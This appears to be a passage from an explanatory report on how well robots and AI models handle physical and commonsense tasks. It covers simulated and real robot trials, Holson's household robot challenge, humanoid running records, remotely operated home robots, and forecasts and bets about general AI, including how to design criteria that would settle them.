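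The easy tasks also have lenient rules or need little handling. On the piano, only the last key presses have to match the melody, so the robot can hit wrong notes before it plays the tune. In the warehouse, it handles nothing. According to Laurente-Ticong, the robots persistently had trouble gripping objects. Every time a robot got the box onto the shelf, it had pressed the box between its palms instead of closing its fingers around it. That works for a box, but not for a plate lying flat on a table or a heap of clothes on a chair.

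In a separate experiment, Artificial Analysis gave the models a breakable dish and told them it was fragile. Seven of the nine models, including Astra, broke it at least once. Any of them could explain how to handle a fragile dish, but here they had to apply that knowledge by choosing a suitable speed and grip. If the dish usually survived, these failures could be missed in an average score.

With only ten attempts per task, a model that fails at laundry every time might still have a true success rate of up to about a quarter. But none of the nine models ever got an item into the drum, so the difficulty is clearly shared. The language models may not be the only cause. Complex handling is especially hard to simulate accurately, as Understanding Robots points out, and cloth, unlike a rigid box, bends and folds. The robot's three-fingered hands may also be poorly suited to the job. If a person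 operated the same simulated robot by remote control, their success rate would show how much of the failure is due to the hands and the simulator.

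## Real robots in laboratories, competitions and paid work

No language model got any laundry into Artificial Analysis's simulated washing machine, yet physical robots had already folded more than 200,000 towels for paying customers. A trial on a physical robot doesn't depend on how well a simulator models cloth. But to interpret a success, readers still need to know who chose the task, how many attempts preceded the filmed one, whether the robot had practised in that room, and whether a person was steering it.

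### Holson's household challenge

The first World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2025, disappointed the roboticist Benjie Holson, who thought people would rather have a robot that does chores than one that boxes. The next month, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, he offered medals for 15 household tasks.

Holson chose tasks that seemed too hard for robots trained in the usual way. In that method, a person steers a robot through a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times, and a neural network learns to imitate the recordings. He said robots trained this way had no useful sense of force or touch, could do little with their fingers except open and close them, and were precise to about 1–3 centimetres. That is enough to fold a towel, but he didn't think it was enough to spread peanut butter or turn a key.

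| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob | Self-closing push door with a lever handle | Self-closing pull door with a lever handle |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt | Turn a sock inside out | Hang up a dress shirt that has one sleeve inside out |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Unlock a door with a key from a keyring |
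| Fingertips | Roll up matching socks | Use a dog waste bag | Peel an orange without a tool |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge | Clean peanut butter off its own hand | Wash a greasy pan |

To win a medal, a team had to be the first to publish an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot doing the task on its own. The robot was allowed up to ten times as long as Holson had taken.

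He expected a robot to get through the easiest door by December, and IHMC Robotics did it by mid-October, with a time of 18 seconds. He thought the shirt was 3 to 10 years away. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, he said he had generally expected some bronze medals in the first month or two, silver and gold in the next six months, and the hardest tasks after a year or a year and a half.

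On 22 December 2025, Physical Intelligence published *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics*, with videos of its robots doing most of the tasks. Scientific American counted 11 of the 15. The company's post describes ten, plus an orange that the robot peeled with a tool, which the company does not count because it broke the rules. The key task is also doubtful, because Holson wanted someone to drop the keys into the robot's hand, but the robot picked its key up from a table. He still lists his version as unclaimed.

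Another company, Sunday Robotics, rolled up the socks. That left the orange, the lever-handle push door and the shirt. Holson had thought the shirt would take longest, partly because a strong, dexterous hand has to fit inside the sleeve. Physical Intelligence's gripper is too wide to fit.

The robots had no force sensors and judged pressure from camera images alone. Holson had expected some tasks to need force feedback and others to need hands with many fingers. "I was wrong on all those counts," he wrote, in a passage reprinted in Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*.

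This is better evidence than most robot videos because someone outside the company chose the tasks, and he chose them because he thought the current method would fail at them. Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen was a similar challenge. In both cases, an expert underestimated what a machine could learn from enough examples.

### From one success to a dependable skill

A robot can earn one of Holson's medals with its first success, which can come long before it is dependable. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average. A robot with that success rate has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, so its makers can soon film a success even though it fails nearly half the time. The average score with partial credit was 72%, which means failed attempts averaged about 42% if a success counts as 100%. The company said it had not done everything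 it could to raise the success rate.

The same caution applies to longer videos. Robots and Startups quotes Figure's claim that its humanoid carried out 61 actions in a row over four minutes without human control. If each action succeeds independently, a robot needs a success rate of 98.9% per action to finish such a sequence half the time. But if the company could pick the best of twenty attempts, 95% per action would probably be enough to get one complete run. So the video shows that the robot can do the whole sequence, but readers need the number of attempts to judge how reliable it is.

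Most of the Olympic tasks took less than nine hours of training data each. Physical Intelligence used these recordings to train π0.6, a model already trained on many other robot tasks, and, for comparison, a standard vision-language model without that earlier training. The standard model never completed a task and averaged 9% progress, so training on other robot tasks helped a great deal with the new ones.

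The Toyota Research Institute found something similar in 1,800 physical and 47,000 simulated trials. Rivière and Denain (2026) report in *Where Autonomy Works*, written for Epoch AI, that a general model the institute adapted to each task did at least as well as specialised models on nearly all of them. These results suggest that many manual tasks lie on something like Dreyfus's continuum, since learning some of them makes others easier to learn. Physical Intelligence goes further and argues that Moravec's paradox is due to a lack of data. Its results support this for tasks that people can demonstrate to a robot, but it developed the model and ran the tests itself.

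None of this shows whether the robot could use a different key or turn a different sock inside out. Holson said a new table, different lighting and another sock might be enough to make it fail. Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned its key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had learned those particular locks. Holson estimated that each step towards generality takes about ten times as much data. Two such steps would increase the recordings needed for a single task from nine hours to 900, or more than five months of 40-hour weeks.

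The results still changed his mind about robots in the home. He used to think they were at least 15 years away and now says at least six, because he had not expected even a plausible demonstration so soon. He gives no upper limit. He compares robots to Waymo's self-driving cars, which were on the road in 2009, although he couldn't buy a ride in one until 2024.

Holson then published 15 harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Part II. Some require speed, such as catching an egg, hammering in a nail or throwing a yo-yo. Others require finer finger control, such as sorting a hand of cards, or cooperation, such as carrying a coffee table through a door with a person. A robot gets 46 minutes to put on a duvet cover. Holson also tightened the standard for cleaning after readers complained that a robot could pass the earlier tasks by waving a sponge around. A robot must now clean up a large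 ketchup spill without leaving a trace. The post lists no winners, so these tasks don't yet add to the evidence from the first set.

### Faster than people, but unable to stop

Robots have overtaken people at running. In April 2026, a humanoid called Lightning, made by the phone maker Honor, ran the Beijing half marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human world record. The previous year's winning robot took 2 hours and 40 minutes, according to Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026). Robots broke more records in August at the second World Humanoid Robot Games, where 666 teams entered 2,056 robots. Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026) lists the main records.

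| Event | Best robot, August 2026 | Men's world record |
|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 metres | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 metres | 2 min 21.6 s | 3 min 26 s |
| High jump | 2.88 m, standing | 2.45 m, with a run-up |

The robots' performance improved greatly in a single year. The fastest robot at the 2025 Games ran 100 metres in 21.50 seconds, according to New Scientist's *On your marks, get set, fall!* (2025), and the best standing high jump was 0.95 metres.

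Running is a very old skill, so it should be hard for machines if Moravec's evolutionary explanation is right. Yet robots outran people before they could reliably make a sandwich. One reason is that simulators are good enough to teach a robot to run, as even Goldberg accepts. Alan Fern, a computer scientist who helped build an earlier running robot, told Scientific American that the walking itself involved no scientific advance and that the gains came from engineering and investment. Lightning's main innovation was a liquid cooling system for its motors.

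The robots' bodies also suited them to little besides running. Lightning had large hip and knee motors, light shins and small arms. Scott Walter, who assesses robot companies for an investment fund, told Live Science that the record-breakers at the Games had no hands or wrists. He said they could accelerate in a straight line but not stop without crashing. He presumably meant the sprinters, since the 1,500-metre runners had to turn inside a skating oval. The 100-metre champion hit a padded barrier just after the finish, according to OPB's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026).

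Only 38% of the half-marathon entries ran autonomously, and people steered the rest by remote control. Even the autonomous robots followed a course that their teams had mapped and rehearsed, with support crews behind them. Lightning crashed into a barricade and fell, and its handlers had to set it upright. At the Games, just over 40% of the events required robots to act without direct human control.

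Rodney Brooks called the half marathon a publicity stunt. If a person runs 21 kilometres, we can infer a good deal about their balance, eyesight and stamina, but a robot's performance in the race predicts little about its abilities other than running. Fern would have been more impressed by a robot that could get through an unfamiliar, crowded market without hitting anyone.

Jonathan Hurst, who built the earlier robot with Fern, thinks such criticism sets the bar too high, like complaining that the first cars couldn't fly. He points out that few people noticed in 2021 when their robot learned by trial and error to run five kilometres outdoors, and that teams around the world now do this much more cheaply. He is right that the races show progress, but the problem they address is narrow, and his own company has spent much of the past two years making its humanoid, Digit, safe to work in a warehouse.

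### The same model with different controls

Independent tests of useful work are much rarer than races. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* gives cost as the main reason. The RoboArena project divides testing among volunteers, who compare two robot controllers at a time. These comparisons produce ratings like those used in chess. But some volunteer teams often failed to finish their assigned evaluations. If testers can abandon a comparison when their own model is losing, the ratings become unreliable.

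A small trial by Robocurve, a company that develops tests for AI-controlled robots, shows another problem with comparing scores. Laurente-Ticong reports that the company asked GPT-6 Astra to stand three bottles upright using physical robot arms, first with the original control software and then with a modified version. The modified version let Astra change the speed of a movement and send several commands in a single response.

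| | Original controls | Modified controls |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average AI cost per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

The AI cost per success, including failed attempts, fell from about $329 to under $13. The saving is too large to be luck. The rise in the success rate is less certain, because ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 69%. If the change had made no difference, a gap this large between the success rates would still occur about 3% of the time.

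The model was the same in both halves of the trial, so poor judgement about bottles does not explain all of Astra's earlier failures. As on ARC-AGI-3, the harness accounted for part of the low score. Standing up three bottles still took four minutes, which is slow.

Language models can increasingly write such software. Robocurve used OpenAI's Codex to develop the new controls. Separately, Anthropic connected Claude Opus 4.7 to a robot dog and gave the model tasks that teams of people had attempted earlier. On every task that at least one team had completed, the model was at least ten times faster. The experiment mainly measured skill at programming a robot, but it shows how progress on written tasks could speed up progress on physical ones.

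Training the model to write better control programs can help too. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes a small language model that practised in a simulator and received a reward whenever its code produced a successful movement. Its success rate at stacking cubes rose from 4% to 44% in simulation. The same model reached 76% on a physical arm, without the usual drop from simulation to reality, although the tasks may not have been identical.

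### Fourteen tasks, from warehouses to kitchens

Demonstrations and small trials show what a robot can do at its best. *Where Autonomy Works*, by Rivière and Denain, examines whether robots can already do useful work. They chose 14 tasks, took the best robot of any shape for each, and considered its reliability, speed, cost and ability to handle new places and objects. They excluded robots that follow a fixed script or are controlled by a person, which rules out most industrial robots.

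They sorted the tasks into five levels:

- **Early research:** robots have shown only fragments of the task.
- **Significant limits in lab:** robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
- **Validated in lab:** robots can do most of what the task requires, fairly reliably, in controlled surroundings.
- **Pilot deployment:** robots do the work for real, but in a limited area or with a limited scope.
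- **Production deployment:** robots do the work commercially, with proven economic value.

| Task | Level, February 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Picking and placing varied items | Production | Robots from Amazon and Boston Dynamics work in warehouses |
| Navigating underwater | Production | Several companies' vehicles inspect pipes and seabeds |
| Carrying a person through a building | Pilot | Self-driving wheelchairs take passengers between floors at Narita Airport |
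| Delivering food | Pilot | Robots and drones serve small zones in a few cities |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor | Validated in lab | A humanoid was 95% accurate for an hour, at a quarter of human speed |
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | A robot has shown every part of the job, but often needs several tries |
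| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits | Robots have plugged in cables only where the ports are easy to reach |
| Inserting small objects | Significant limits | Robots have used keys and laced shoes, usually 3–5 times slower than people |
| Watering plants | Significant limits | One robot spilled water on the floor and poured it on the leaves |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits | Robots do parts of the job, but none does all of it |
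| Taking out the trash | Significant limits | No robot has taken the bag out of an indoor bin or closed it |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research | A robot positions planks while a person drives the screws |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research | Robots grill meat or make an omelette, but none has made pasta |

Navigation came first because it tolerates small errors. A robot can be ten centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Navigation also avoids contact with objects, which simulators model poorly. Battery life is now a bigger constraint for many of these machines, and the best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a charge.

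Warehouse picking involves contact, but it came early because the task is simple and the company can design the surroundings to suit the robot. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that handles anything from books to bags of sweets, works in an area without people and calls for help when it can't handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, but an employee has to bring it to the right spot. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems are over 99% reliable, and perhaps 99.9%.

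Small changes in a task can remove that advantage. FedEx's chief executive said the company's loading and unloading robots were "not ready for prime time yet", because packages come in every size, shape and weight.

The levels depend partly on how Rivière and Denain defined the tasks. To pass at cooking, a robot must learn a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations, whereas the underwater task requires no handling of objects. Cooking might have moved up a level under an easier definition, as Rivière and Denain partly acknowledge when they compare it with furniture assembly. Some of their reliability estimates are also indirect. For example, they infer a figure well above 99% for underwater vehicles from customers' years of continued use.

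Slowness is less of a problem for a household robot because it can work while its owner is out. Rivière and Denain add that a robot can make up for lost speed by working 20 hours a day. But that is only 2.5 times as long as a person's eight-hour shift, and they say robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower.

The ranking broadly supports Dreyfus's view of where the difficulty lies, since robots do best where someone has limited what can happen. Self-driving cars are the main exception. They work on public streets, where children run out and lorries block lanes, and Stanford HAI says they have reached mass-scale deployment with promising early safety records. They still work within set areas, sometimes with people monitoring them. Brachman and Levesque used self-driving cars as their main example of brittleness, but the cars now provide some of the best evidence that machines can do useful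 work in open surroundings.

### Towels, and homes the robot had not seen

The best figures for continuous handling work come from the company Dyna Robotics. Rivière and Denain report that one of its robots folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with a success rate of 99.4%. In a later commercial project, Dyna's system folded more than 200,000 towels for ten clients in three months, and 99% met the quality standard. The rejects would come to about two per client per day, which a laundry can easily refold by hand.

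The report puts the napkin robot at about 60% of human speed. The robot folded 850 napkins in 24 hours, or one every 102 seconds, so at that ratio a person would take about a minute per napkin. Either the fold was elaborate or the comparison assumes a slow worker.

Towels and napkins are nearly identical, so these results show endurance more than versatility. Physical Intelligence has better evidence of transfer. It reports that π0.6 folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home outside its training data. An earlier model, π0.5, learned from recordings in about 104 homes and then tidied bedrooms in new ones. It did almost as well there as a model trained in the test homes.

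These results count against the view that each new home is a new obstacle. If varied training data prepares a robot for new homes, then collecting more of it is a way to make further progress, at least in laundry and tidying. It may not be enough for other household tasks. Rivière and Denain found no tests with unfamiliar appliances, or with ordinary variations such as dried food on a plate or a nearly full dishwasher.

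Since their report, Physical Intelligence has tested π0.6 in two workplaces. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a laundry robot at a dry cleaner's ran autonomously 92% of the time, and that a warehouse robot packed 165 items an hour, or one every 22 seconds. At the laundry robot's rate, a person would have to step in for about 38 minutes of an eight-hour shift. One person could perhaps look after several such robots, which makes more sense for a business than for a family with only one robot.

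Humanoids have also started to do paid work. The humanoid Digit has moved more than 100,000 storage bins for the logistics company GXO, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)*. But most humanoids still appear in demonstrations, performances and research, experts told Ibrahim and Chan for *Humanoid Chinese robots are smashing running records set by humans* (2026).

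### Who steers the robot at home

The most prominent humanoid for the home is NEO, made by 1X. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month, and 1X began full production in California on 30 April 2026, according to Dr. Web's *1X NEO Humanoid* (2026). Buyers can schedule a session in which a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset sees through the robot's cameras and controls its movements. Having a NEO at home therefore does not necessarily mean that the robot does the chores by itself.

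The Wall Street Journal spent a day with NEO at 1X's headquarters in October 2025. According to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*, NEO did not complete a single task on its own, and a person controlled everything it did. In February 2026, BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reported that NEO could do only very basic things alone, such as opening a door, and probably could not manage anything that took longer than 30 seconds. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, had said it would do most tasks autonomously in 2026, though not very well at first. In November 2026, *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, still reported that the first owners' robots could do only basic tasks by themselves.

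NEO was slow even under human control. In an early press trial, it took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. The operator already had the common sense these chores require, so some of the shortfall must come from the robot's body, the remote link or the operator's lack of practice, and a better AI model alone would not fix it. 1X has worked on the body. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes hands that can sense touch and control their force, but adds that NEO still needs reliable autonomy for everyday chores.

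Other companies depend on remote operators. Unitree tells customers that most tasks will require remote operators at first. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses for more than six months, but that people had to take over in many unusual cases. Brachman and Levesque think common sense matters most in such cases, so the share of time a robot works alone can make it look more capable than it is.

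1X offers remote sessions partly because they also produce training data. Recordings from homes would be much more varied than those from Goldberg's parcel-sorting robots. If 1,000 owners each booked two hours a week and agreed to share the data, 1X would collect about 104,000 hours a year, more than a third of the 270,000 hours that Generalist AI announced in 2025.

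## Forecasts, bets and criteria fixed in advance

Papert complained in 1968 that Dreyfus never said how much progress would prove him wrong. Others have since committed themselves in writing. Holson, for example, gave expected dates for his household tasks. Some of these people's dates have passed, so we can check who was right and whether the tests they chose could settle anything.

### Laundry, LEGO and a race

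In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when machines would reach a series of milestones. Grace's group, AI Impacts, repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. According to the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions stayed the same, so changes in the answers mostly reflect changed opinions or different respondents. Three of the 2016 milestones concern physical skill.

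| Milestone | Median date given in 2016 | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothes-shop employee | About 2022 | Robots fold T-shirts well, but published results don't show them matching people's speed |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its pieces and instructions | About the end of 2024 | Still far off, judging by robots' trouble with IKEA furniture |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | About 2028 | Probably within reach since April 2026 |

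The evidence for the third is indirect. At its half-marathon pace, Lightning would cover 5 kilometres in just under 12 minutes, while the best human runners take more than 12 and a half. In the half-marathon it had the help of a mapped course, but it also ran more than four times as far.

The median date is the year by which the typical respondent thought a milestone as likely as not. Missing two out of three is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least two half the time. The predicted order is more informative. Researchers expected the laundry milestone first and the race last, perhaps because beating a champion sounds harder than doing a shop assistant's job. They did not foresee how much easier it would be to train a robot in simulation to run than to use its hands.

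*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers to the 2023 survey. They gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 an AI system would be able to do each of three tasks that don't require a body: build a payment website from scratch, write a song that passes for a popular musician's, and fine-tune a language model by itself.

Their longer forecasts depended heavily on the wording. They gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation would become fully automatable by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job, yet the answers are 69 years apart. The date for tasks had also moved 13 years closer since the 2022 survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from late 2019 that used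 a slightly looser definition, requiring machines to do only "every or almost every task" that people can.

Even when a survey's wording is fixed, an analyst has to turn the answers into a date. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) explains that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst fits a curve to each person's three points and then combines the curves, and both steps involve judgement. Suppose half the respondents are almost sure that a milestone is five years away and the other half are almost sure that it is forty years away. Almost any year in between could then be the group's 50% date, although hardly anyone expects the milestone to happen then.

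### Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks has kept a public record of his forecasts since 1 January 2018. He gave most of them as "no earlier than" a certain year, added a "by" date to a few, and promised to review them every January until 2050. The table combines his assessments from *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) and a mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

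| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's assessment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | Not before 2030, but by 2040 | Very slow progress on hands with fingers, much more on suction grippers |
| A robot gets around almost any US home, including steps and clutter | Laboratory demonstration not before 2026, expensive product not before 2030, affordable one not before 2035 | No demonstration, and the product dates are "in real danger" |
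| A robot helps elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | Not before 2028 | No dependable demonstration of even one of them |
| A robot carries a parcel from a vehicle to inside the front door | Laboratory demonstration not before 2025, in use not before 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
| A conversational agent remembers long-term context and avoids repetitive patterns | Laboratory demonstration not before 2023, in use in 2025 | Too optimistic, because long-term memory is still missing |

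Brooks already counts the predictions about elderly care and parcels as correct, about 18 months early, because he sees no chance of either robot being in use before 2028. He says he had expected more progress.

These successes are less impressive than they look, because a "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if something happens too soon. If nobody ever builds a parcel robot, Brooks's prediction about it will still count as correct every year until 2050. He took a bigger risk when he predicted that a generally accepted "next big thing" in AI would emerge no earlier than 2023 and by 2027, and large language models filled that role in 2023. Of the robot predictions in the table, only the one about hands has a "by" date, so slow progress could refute only that one.

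Brooks also judges his own forecasts. In 2018 he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo's service looks very much like that, but he leaves the prediction open because people can still intervene remotely. Another of his predictions was that such services would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. For that one he decided to count cars with remote help, because he was confident of being right even by this looser standard. If he applied it to the first prediction, he would have to mark that prediction as too pessimistic.

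He has a good reason to care about remote help, though. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a person a request to confirm. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but so many requests arrived at once that replies were slow, and waiting cars blocked junctions. On an ordinary day, a passenger might not have noticed that the cars relied on people.

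In 2025, Brooks added a forecast that deployable dexterity "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036." He says dexterity may improve markedly and still be pathetic, so two people could watch the same robot in 2036 and disagree about whether he was right. His descriptions of children would make better tests. He points out that a four-year-old can open doors with handles they have never seen, and that a nine-year-old can do nearly everything a delivery driver does, if the parcels are light. Someone could take a robot and several nine-year-olds to the same unfamiliar houses and compare them.

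### Winograd scores and a model Ferrari

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from its users, has two long-running questions about general AI, each with more than 1,800 forecasters. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested* gives the original criteria for the easier question, about "weakly general" AI. A single system must pass a fairly weak Turing test, do well on the mathematics section of an American university entrance exam, and learn the old Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. It must also score at least 90% on "a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge", such as WinoGrande, but none of the tests requires a robot.

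The harder question does. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, lists four criteria:

- passing a two-hour Turing test in which the judges ask difficult questions and can send images and sound
- getting at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a broad test of knowledge
- solving 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first try
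- assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent kit, from written instructions and without human control

In late October 2026, Metaculus gave 3 September 2027 as its central estimate for the easier question and 8 November 2030 for the harder one. Its ranges were wide, from September 2026 to November 2029 for the easier question and from March 2028 to October 2036 for the harder one. Manifold's smaller market gave an average of 2036 for the harder question. An average tends to be later than a median when some people think the event could be many decades away, so the two sites may disagree less than it seems.

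These estimates have changed a lot. The Decoder once reported a community estimate of January 2026 for weakly general AI, about 25 years earlier than the estimate in early 2020. That month passed with the question still open. In March 2026, Longterm Wiki's copy of the harder question showed an estimate of September 2032, which had moved almost two years closer in about seven months.

Some observers think the easier question is nearly settled. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays a February post by Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania researcher who studies the use of AI. He wrote that only the Atari game remained and that GPT-3 had met the Winograd criterion. But GPT-3 fell just short of 90% on the standard set. And if Morgenstern is right that the schemas did not require commonsense reasoning, a system could meet this criterion without demonstrating such reasoning.

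The harder question combines language and physical skill, so its forecast date is hard to interpret. A system has to meet all four criteria, so its chance of success by a given date can't be higher than its chance of meeting the least likely one. Suppose forecasters give the three criteria about conversation, knowledge and programming a 95% chance of being met together by the end of 2030, and the model car criterion a 50% chance. The chance of meeting all four is then at most 50%. Someone pessimistic about conversation but optimistic about robots could arrive at the same figure.

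The question may therefore stay open for years after models have met every criterion that involves only words and pictures. Written instructions for the car are the easy part for a language model. Fitting the pieces together is closer to inserting small objects and assembling furniture, which Rivière and Denain placed near the bottom of their scale in February 2026. If robots catch up last, the fact that the question is still open won't prove that machines lack everyday knowledge.

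### A bet without a kitchen

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms. If AI systems can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those odds, the bet favors Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 91% (20,000 divided by 22,000). In an early copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave him a 17% chance.

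A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide, and may take months to do so. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but not build ten completely separate systems. The judges will consider whether a task is feasible at a modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, so a task that nobody has attempted doesn't automatically count against Brundage.

Marcus and Brundage say that four of the tasks are ones an ordinary adult might manage. One is to watch a new film, follow the plot twists, know when to laugh and explain why the characters act as they do. The closest evidence, from the pictures and short videos in Humanity's Sixth Sense, is discouraging for Brundage. Even the best model did far worse than people, and models often failed to infer motives or earlier events. A full-length film gives more context than a short clip, but also more to keep track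 of.

Another task is to read a new novel and reliably answer questions about it, including questions about things the text only implies. This should be easier for language models because they don't have to interpret pictures. The forecast in the early Metaculus copy was a 99% chance that AI would be able to answer questions about a novel before 2030. The third ordinary task, writing biographies and obituaries to the standard of The New York Times without inventing facts, depends more on accuracy and style than on common sense.

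The video-game task is probably the closest to completion. A system must learn the basics of almost any new game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it. Astra has already done something similar on ARC-AGI-3, although those games are turn-based and many commercial games run in real time.

Whatever happens with these four, the final result will be weak evidence about common sense. Three of the other tasks are writing Pulitzer-worthy books, writing Oscar-worthy screenplays, and making Nobel-worthy scientific discoveries. Brundage needs eight successes, so machines must do at least one of these three even if they do all the other tasks. Marcus could therefore win even if AI does everything on the list that an ordinary adult can do.

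They also left out physical tasks, such as making a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they did not want the result to depend on hardware advances and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, suggested a simpler kitchen test in which a robot enters an ordinary house it has never seen and makes a cup of coffee. It has to find the kitchen, the coffee, a mug and the coffee machine, then work out which buttons to press. Most adults could do this with some searching. The test combines everyday knowledge with moving around and handling things.

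Robots have tidied bedrooms in unfamiliar homes, but Wozniak's test requires a robot to operate an unfamiliar coffee machine, which is the part it can practise least beforehand.

As a formal criterion, the coffee test leaves a lot open, including whether the robot may take an hour, break a mug, ask the owner where the filters are, or bring its own kettle and a jar of instant coffee. The robot should clearly be allowed to open the wrong cupboard, since people often do that in an unfamiliar kitchen.

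### What makes a criterion informative

A good criterion is one that both sides would find awkward to explain away. If a machine met it, a sceptic would have to become less sceptical, and if no machine met it by the date, an optimist would have to become less optimistic. The cases above suggest six conditions:

- The wording is fixed before anyone knows the result. Small differences matter, as the gap between 2047 and 2116 shows, and so does a later decision about whether remote help counts.
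- The items are unseen. Testers choose the questions, houses or objects after the developers have finished training the system.
- There is a proper human baseline. Enough people attempt the same items under the same conditions, with the same time limit.
- The machine makes repeated attempts, and the testers report all of them. A robot that can make coffee in only half of all houses has an even chance of passing a test in one house, but would get through ten in a row only about once in a thousand tries.
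- No remote operator takes part. If someone has to step in for safety, the testers count that attempt as a failure.
- The judge is independent of both the forecaster and the developer.

The next table applies these conditions to the two Metaculus criteria that concern common sense and physical skill most directly.

| Condition | 90% on a Winograd test | Assembling the model Ferrari |
|---|---|---|
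| Fixed wording | Partly, since any "robust version" or comparable test will do | Partly, since an equivalent kit or a similar demonstration will do |
| Unseen items | No, many well-known items and their answers are public | No, developers can practise on the kit named in the question |
| Human baseline | Yes, people must be able to score over 90% on the test used | Weak, it is enough that some people can build the kit |
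| Repeated trials | Many different questions, but no repeated runs | No, one success is enough |
| No remote operator | Not relevant | Yes, the robot must work autonomously |
| Independent judge | Not necessarily, a credible statement by the developers is enough | Not necessarily, for the same reason |

The faults in both criteria mostly make them easier to meet. A company could train a robot on the same Ferrari kit a thousand times, film its only success and satisfy the question, even if the robot could not build any other kit. But because the criteria are lenient, failure would be strong evidence against forecasts of general manual skill by the mid-2030s, if nobody can get a robot to build the car even once by then, with years of practice on a known kit.

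Small changes to the test would make success equally informative. An independent judge could buy ten different kits on the morning of the test, give the same kits to the robot and a group of hobby model-makers, and allow the robot as much time as the slowest model-maker needed. Each kit would contain parts the robot had never handled, so practice on the Ferrari would help only if it had taught the robot something about assembling models in general.

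## What can be extrapolated from the recent trend

A criterion such as the ten unseen model kits defines success but gives no date. To get a date, forecasters usually extend recent scores. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Scores on tests of common sense have risen quickly.
2. They will keep rising along the same curve until they reach the human level.
3. The ability behind the test is rising about as fast as the score.
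4. Abilities that these tests leave out, including physical skill, are rising too.
5. Machines will therefore close the gap to people at around the date the curve gives.

Scores have risen on most of the tests described so far, but it is less certain that machines will keep closing the gap to human common sense. Dreyfus warned against assuming that a rise will continue, which he called the first-step fallacy. Rising scores can also be misleading because of how researchers choose their tests, or because nobody measures progress on the abilities that matter.

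### Which curve to extend

The best score on SimpleBench rose from 41.7% in September 2024 to 81.9% in June 2026, a gain of 40.2 percentage points in 21 months, or 1.91 points a month. At that rate, the remaining 18.1 points would take another 9.5 months, and a model would answer every question correctly by the spring of 2027.

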